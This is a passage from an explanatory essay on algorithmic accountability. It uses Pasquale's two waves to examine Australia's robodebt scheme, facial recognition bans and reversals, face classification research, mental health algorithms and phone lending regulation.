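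Thierer mainly argues that developers discover how a product fails when people use it, so a rule that prevents early use also keeps them from learning how to make it safer. Regulators may block products over harms that would never have happened and still miss harms that nobody foresaw. The benefits lost through a refusal are also hard to see, because people never get to use the product. The Swedish trial supports his point about lost benefits, but its researchers learned from a controlled experiment, which a licensing system could also allow.

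Thierer accepts strict controls in some cases, such as when harm is highly probable, irreversible or a direct threat to life. He thinks some police uses of algorithmic profiling may already meet this test, which brings him closer to Pasquale on policing. They still disagree about ordinary commercial and administrative software. Thierer expects most algorithmic failures to be mundane and thinks developers can learn from them. But Australia's robodebt program, which used very simple arithmetic, failed disastrously.

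### Was robodebt repaired or withdrawn?

Pasquale credited the first wave with reversing robodebt, but the case shows that it can be hard to tell a repair from a withdrawal.

Australians on certain benefits report their income every fortnight, and the welfare agency Centrelink adjusts their payments. Since 2001 it had compared these reports with annual tax records. If the figures did not match and the person could not explain why, staff asked the employer or bank for the actual fortnightly earnings. Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), who were lawyers for the people challenging Robodebt, write in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* that Robodebt dropped this step. The system spread the annual income evenly over the period of employment and treated the average as real earnings. It also made people disprove the resulting debt, often with old payslips. The number of potential debts rose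 from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then moves to casual work for the same employer at A$200 a fortnight and claims a student benefit. The system averages the income to A$1,100 and treats the student as having failed to report A$900 every fortnight. Something similar happened to Deanna Amato. Centrelink claimed that she owed A$3,215 and took her tax refund. After she sued, staff obtained her payslips and found that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$1.48. Later figures showed that it had underpaid her by about A$480. In her case, the human procedure that robodebt had replaced was far more accurate.

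Public criticism from 2017 led to some adjustments, but Centrelink kept the averaging. On November 19, 2019, staff were told in an internal email to claim debts only on the basis of actual fortnightly earnings, Pro Bono Australia reported. The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, called the change one of a series of "refinements", according to Global Government Forum's *Australian court case reveals flaws in 'robo-debt' benefits programme*. Eight days after the email, the Federal Court declared the demand on Amato invalid because Centrelink had no information that could show she owed the money. The government had conceded the point. In 2020 it reduced to zero all debts based on averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act.

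The government presented the change as a repair, but in substance it withdrew the scheme. No formula could recover fortnightly figures from an annual total. Centrelink could correct the method only by collecting the real figures again, which meant giving up the shortcut that had made mass debt-raising possible. The case against the scheme rested on inaccuracy and illegality. Nobody had to show bias against a particular group, and the court did not decide whether governments should automate debt collection at all. Pasquale had reason to credit the first wave, since critics had exposed inaccurate results, but their success ended the system's central method.

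Robodebt gives some support to Thierer's case for permission by default, because the remedies he prefers did eventually work. Amato's lawsuit helped to end the averaging, and class actions won compensation. But SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) shows how slow and incomplete those remedies were. In June 2026, eleven years after the pilot began, a judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. Some victims had gone without food or died by suicide, and the program cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Centrelink had also put the burden of proof on welfare recipients, treating them as guilty until they proved their innocence.

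An independent legal check before launch might have prevented all this, though the case also gives supporters of licensing reason to worry. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who called the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the appeals tribunal ineffective "in presenting any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance". She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Officials willing to do that might also have misled a licensing authority.

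### Do findings of bias help to end systems?

Research suggests that bias is one of several reasons for abandoning automated systems, and not the most common. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, canceled or banned. They recorded every factor that seemed to influence each decision, so one case could count under several factors.

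| Factor | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |

Officials cited doubts about a system's effectiveness more than twice as often as concerns about fairness or privacy. The last row may understate the influence of bias research, because protesters, journalists and lawyers can also use that research. The list contains no systems that survived criticism, so it cannot show whether a finding of bias makes cancellation more likely.

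In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns to end an algorithmic system, of which 24 had succeeded and 16 had not. They chose cases partly for the amount of public information available, so this is not a general success rate. In Arkansas, an algorithm sharply cut the hours of home care that some disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. One of these people asked the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessment. No one in the state could explain the cut, and it took three years and a court ruling to end the system.

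Johnson and colleagues distinguish abandoning a system from repairing it, but they find that campaigns for abandonment usually include a phase of "diagnosis", in which critics gather evidence about how the system works and whom it harms. First-wave researchers have the skills to gather this evidence. In these campaigns, evidence of harm helped people ask whether to build a system, although Powles and Nissenbaum feared that work on bias would divert attention from that question.

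In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe, Solon Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue more broadly that computing research can help people who want fundamental change, though they accept much of the criticism that technical work takes an unjust status quo for granted. Such research can measure a social problem, force officials to state their goals precisely, show the limits of a technical solution, or make an old injustice newly visible. Robodebt is an example of such limits, since simple arithmetic shows that nobody can work out fortnightly earnings from an annual total.

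The weakness of this argument is that researchers do not control how others use their findings. Campaigners can cite a table of error rates as grounds for a ban, and the manufacturer can use the same table to improve the product and sell more of it.

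## What later law and evidence show

Boing Boing covered Pasquale's essay in December 2019 in *Second wave Algorithmic Accountability*. The article explains that critics now ask both what algorithms should do and whether to use one, and it reprints Pasquale's passage on the two waves as complementary. Anyone who read only the headline, "from 'What should algorithms do?' to 'Should we use an algorithm?'", would think the second question had replaced the first.

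Boing Boing also repeats a secondhand story from Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. According to her, China's facial recognition worked poorly on people of African descent until an African government, which Boing Boing does not name, shared its driver's license database as training data. If the story is true, it is an example of the clash Pasquale predicted, in which one side considers a change a repair and the other considers it a harm.

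Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020) summarized the essay and described the first wave as constant work. That September, Pasquale (2020) applied the two waves to medicine in *New Laws of Robotics*, a talk at the launch of his book. He put dermatology software and robotic surgery in the first wave, and automated therapy, robotic caregiving and comprehensive surveillance in the second. In one example, a hospital declines extra training data that would help its software find cancers in minority patients, and then misses a cancer. Pasquale related this to the doctrine of corporate negligence, which requires hospitals to keep adequate equipment. Ordinary liability law might therefore enforce some first-wave repairs without a new regulator.

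In *The technologies of all dead generations*, the technology writer Ben Tarnoff points out that both waves criticize existing systems, and proposes a third wave that would build new ones. An example is Mastodon, a social network without advertising that runs mostly on volunteers' servers. Tarnoff does not think the waves replace each other. Pasquale has also continued the first wave's work in *Data Access and AI Explainability* (2025), which examines people's rights to see their data and to get an explanation of automated decisions.

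None of this shows that the essay changed any law. San Francisco banned government use of facial recognition in May 2019, six months before the essay appeared. The 40 campaigns that Johnson and colleagues studied show that people refuse algorithmic systems, but not that they got the idea from Pasquale. The essay is more useful as a set of questions to ask about later events.

### Facial recognition: pauses, bans and reversals

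In June 2020 IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, according to Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* (2020). Microsoft then said that it would not sell such software to police until there was federal regulation. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021) reported that Amazon extended its pause in May 2021, and that customers searching for victims of human trafficking had kept their access throughout. Amazon was in effect licensing the technology by purpose, much as Pasquale had suggested, except that Amazon itself made the decision and could reverse it.

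Cities went further. Boston and Portland followed San Francisco, and by the end of 2020 roughly 18 cities had banned police use of facial recognition. Five more did so in 2021, but none did in 2022 or the first half of 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Some governments reversed their bans. Biometric Update's *US local and state leaders push for police use of facial recognition* reported that New Orleans did so in July 2022. Virginia replaced its year-old ban on local police use the same month.

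Virginia's new law made a first-wave test a condition of use. Police could use a facial recognition product only if it had scored at least 98 percent in one test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with little variation between demographic groups. The law also barred real-time surveillance and the use of a match as probable cause for a warrant. A product that scored 98 percent could still be wrong in 20 of 1,000 test searches, and blurred security footage may be harder to match than test photographs. Washington State instead required agencies to test the software beforehand in the conditions where they would use it.

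Better accuracy helped cause these reversals. Carrier Management (2022) reported that NIST had found significant progress across the industry, and that Department of Homeland Security tests showed little variation by skin tone or gender. These results eased lawmakers' doubts. But in the same month as Homeland Security, the General Services Administration reported that major products disproportionately failed to match African Americans. Rising crime and heavier lobbying also contributed to the reversals, but a ban based on error rates is still vulnerable once those rates fall.

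Public audits probably contributed to the progress. When Raji and Buolamwini retested face classifiers a year after *Gender Shades*, the companies named in the first audit had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a company not named in the first audit made no such improvement. Some critics of Virginia's law thought such gains did not address the main problem. Os Keyes of the University of Washington compared the accuracy test to checking that a gun isn't racist, when "the real problem is the person holding it."

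Both kinds of objection came up in Milwaukee in February 2026, when more than 60 residents attended a hearing on police use of facial recognition. One speaker cited federal tests in which false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Black people. Homeland Security had reported only small differences, so results seem to depend heavily on the product and the test. Others feared that federal agents would use the city's data to track immigrants and protesters. Biometrica, a company, had offered the police access to facial recognition in exchange for 2.5 million jail and booking photos.

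Milwaukee's police chief banned facial recognition within a day, until the department finished writing a policy, according to Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026). Before the ban, the department had kept using the technology while drafting the policy. The civilian commission that held the hearing could question the chief but had little power to stop him, because the state legislature had taken away its authority over police policy.

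It is unclear how many crimes go unsolved because of bans on facial recognition. Milwaukee's police said the software had helped identify suspects in shootings and sexual assaults, and their union called it useful for generating leads. The American Civil Liberties Union examined 16 cases that the department had cited in presentations and found that the police reports in a handful of them did not mention facial recognition. Even a complete list of successes would not show how many suspects detectives would have identified without the software. In New Orleans, officials cited a 67 percent rise in homicides over two years as a reason to lift the city's ban, but the ban had been in force for only part of that time.

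American states now limit facial recognition mostly by setting conditions on its use. Rutgers Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) notes that several states prohibit arrests based only on a match, while Washington and Colorado require testing and accountability reports before agencies use the software. A public laboratory can measure accuracy in advance, but it cannot determine whether a city should be able to identify everyone at a demonstration. In Milwaukee, no elected body had decided that question before the police began using the software.

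### Face classification: a reason to refuse the research

Pasquale had asked whether anyone should try to infer criminality from faces, but gave no reason to stop. In June 2020 more than 2,000 academics protested against research of this kind. Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson made a fuller argument in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which compares such software to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from the face, and calls for the software to be abolished. The paper proposes that American lawmakers declare it unfair and deceptive in itself, prohibit it under biometric privacy law and ban it in places open to the public.

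Stark and Hutson offer two reasons for abolition. The first is that the products predict no better than a random number generator. The second is that ranking people by their bodies is "oppressive and unjust". The first reason would not apply to a product that worked, and some researchers say theirs do. According to the title of one paper that Stark and Hutson cite, neural networks detect sexual orientation from photographs more accurately than people can. If that is right, the software is more dangerous, because a hostile government or family could use it. The case for abolition therefore has to rest on the second reason.

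Predicting criminality from faces has a further problem, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute described in its summary of an article on the subject. Researchers train the software on photographs of people whom the justice system has labeled criminals, and those labels reflect whom the police chose to stop and whom juries chose to believe. If officers search one neighborhood twice as often as another with the same amount of crime, its residents will be overrepresented among the "criminal" faces. A larger dataset collected in the same way would not fix this, because it would reproduce the same pattern more precisely.

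The European Union's AI Act has banned some of these uses since February 2025. It prohibits software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits software that uses biometric data to infer a person's sexual orientation or political opinions, and crime predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Legislators judged these whole categories in advance rather than having officials assess each product. But the Act exempts systems built only for scientific research, so it leaves open Pasquale's question of whether the research should be done.

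Refusing to use these systems probably gives up less here than in the other fields, because an employer who cannot scan applicants' faces for character can still interview them. But Stark and Hutson expect defenders to cite innovation and accessibility, and with its medical exception the EU accepts that reading a person's face may sometimes help that person.

### Mental health software: therapy and surveillance

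In *Ethics and Law in Research on Algorithmic and Data-Driven Technology* (2021), Piers Gooding and Timothy Kariotis used Pasquale's questions to review 132 studies that applied algorithms to mental health. They found that scholars in the field had seldom asked who benefits from the data, who bears the burden or which systems deserve to be built. Only 20 of the studies discussed ethics even briefly, and none discussed law in any depth. Only four seem to have involved people with experience of mental health problems as anything other than research subjects.

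Their figures also suggest that Pasquale's example was too narrow. He worried about apps replacing therapists, but only five of the 132 studies concerned chatbots. The largest group, 53 studies, analyzed social media, mostly to detect illness in individuals or estimate how common it was in a population. Across all the technologies, 57 studies focused on detection or diagnosis and 49 on prognosis, treatment or support. Software that finds signs of depression in a person's posts doesn't replace a therapist, but an employer or insurer could misuse it, and more accurate software would be more useful to them. Pasquale came closer to this problem in his 2020 talk, where he listed surveillance beside automated therapy.

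Gooding and Kariotis searched only published research, not commercial products, and finished in February 2020, before today's chatbots. Their counts therefore describe what researchers were building when Pasquale wrote, not the present market.

University ethics boards approved some of these projects before they began. These boards look mainly at whether a study protects its participants, and even a careful one would not normally ask whether a clinic should later use the software in place of staff. Several teams working with social media skipped the review because the posts were public. Another team, which surveyed online gamers to predict psychological disorders, said that its university had no such board.

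In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making treatment decisions but let licensed professionals use it for supporting tasks. The rule resembles Pasquale's first new law of robotics, that AI should complement professionals. It also means officials don't have to judge each product, but it excludes good chatbots along with bad ones.

How much benefit a ban on therapy chatbots would lose depends on what care patients would otherwise get. Supporters of digital care hope to reach billions of people who have no treatment, so the relevant trial for them compares a chatbot with a waiting list. Pasquale worries about displacement. Testing that concern requires comparing the chatbot with a therapist, because an insurer may offer the software to people who now see one. A chatbot could do well in the first trial and badly in the second. A law that banned chatbots only as substitutes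 for existing care would lose fewer of the benefits than a general ban, but officials would have to find out which patients had lost a therapist.

### Phone lending: when a repaid loan counts as a success

In his 2020 talk, Pasquale used an invented borrower, Joe, to show what accurate predictions of repayment leave out. Joe takes a loan at 35 percent annual interest. To repay it, he buys no food for his children for a few days and falls behind on the rent. The lender makes a profit, and Pasquale asks whether its software records the loan as a success. If it does, the software will learn to look for more borrowers like Joe and will find more of them as its predictions improve.

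*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) makes the general version of this argument. Narayanan holds that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people", so critics need to examine the organization that uses the algorithm.

Pasquale also went beyond the 2019 essay by listing remedies for the three kinds of harmful inclusion it had mentioned.

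| Kind of inclusion | The harm | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Predatory | Debt constrains the borrower | Limits on interest; better records of how borrowers fare |
| Creepy | The borrower's data may be turned against them later | Limits on collecting and transferring data; a duty to erase it |
| Subordinating | Credit depends on conduct that keeps the borrower in a lower position | A ban on basing credit on certain conduct |

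A public body can easily apply some of these in advance. An official can read an interest rate off a contract without understanding the algorithm. But a 36 percent cap would stop the Kenyan loans, which charge 100 percent, and still permit Joe's. Protecting Joe requires the second remedy, which would make lenders count missed meals and unpaid rent as failures. That information is harder to get, and a lender who collected it would watch borrowers even more closely, which is the harm in the table's second row.

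Governments have begun to set conditions that lenders must meet before they lend. Kenya, whose phone loans were Pasquale's main example, has required digital lenders to get a license from its central bank since 2022. The EU's AI Act instead requires a private company to assess the effects of credit scoring on fundamental rights before first using it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the company must describe the purpose, the people affected, the specific risks, the human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialize. The company makes this assessment itself. For most high-risk systems, the Act also lets the provider check technical compliance itself, while biometric systems go to an outside body. Under the Act, a lender therefore has to explain its use of credit scoring, as Malgieri and Pasquale wanted, but does not have to persuade an official that the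 loans should be offered.

Refusing such loans would also hurt some borrowers. Vina, another of Pasquale's invented borrowers, has too little credit history for an ordinary lender. She gets a car loan on good terms by giving the lender the data on her phone, and she repays on time. Under a ban, she would not get the car. Researchers cannot tell from repayment figures how many real borrowers resemble Vina and how many resemble Joe, since both repay in full. They could instead compare people who scored just above a lender's cutoff with people who scored just below it. The two groups would be nearly alike except that one could borrow, so later differences in food, rent and other debts would probably come from the loans. A licensing authority could require lenders to hand over the scores for such a study and base the terms of license renewal on the results.
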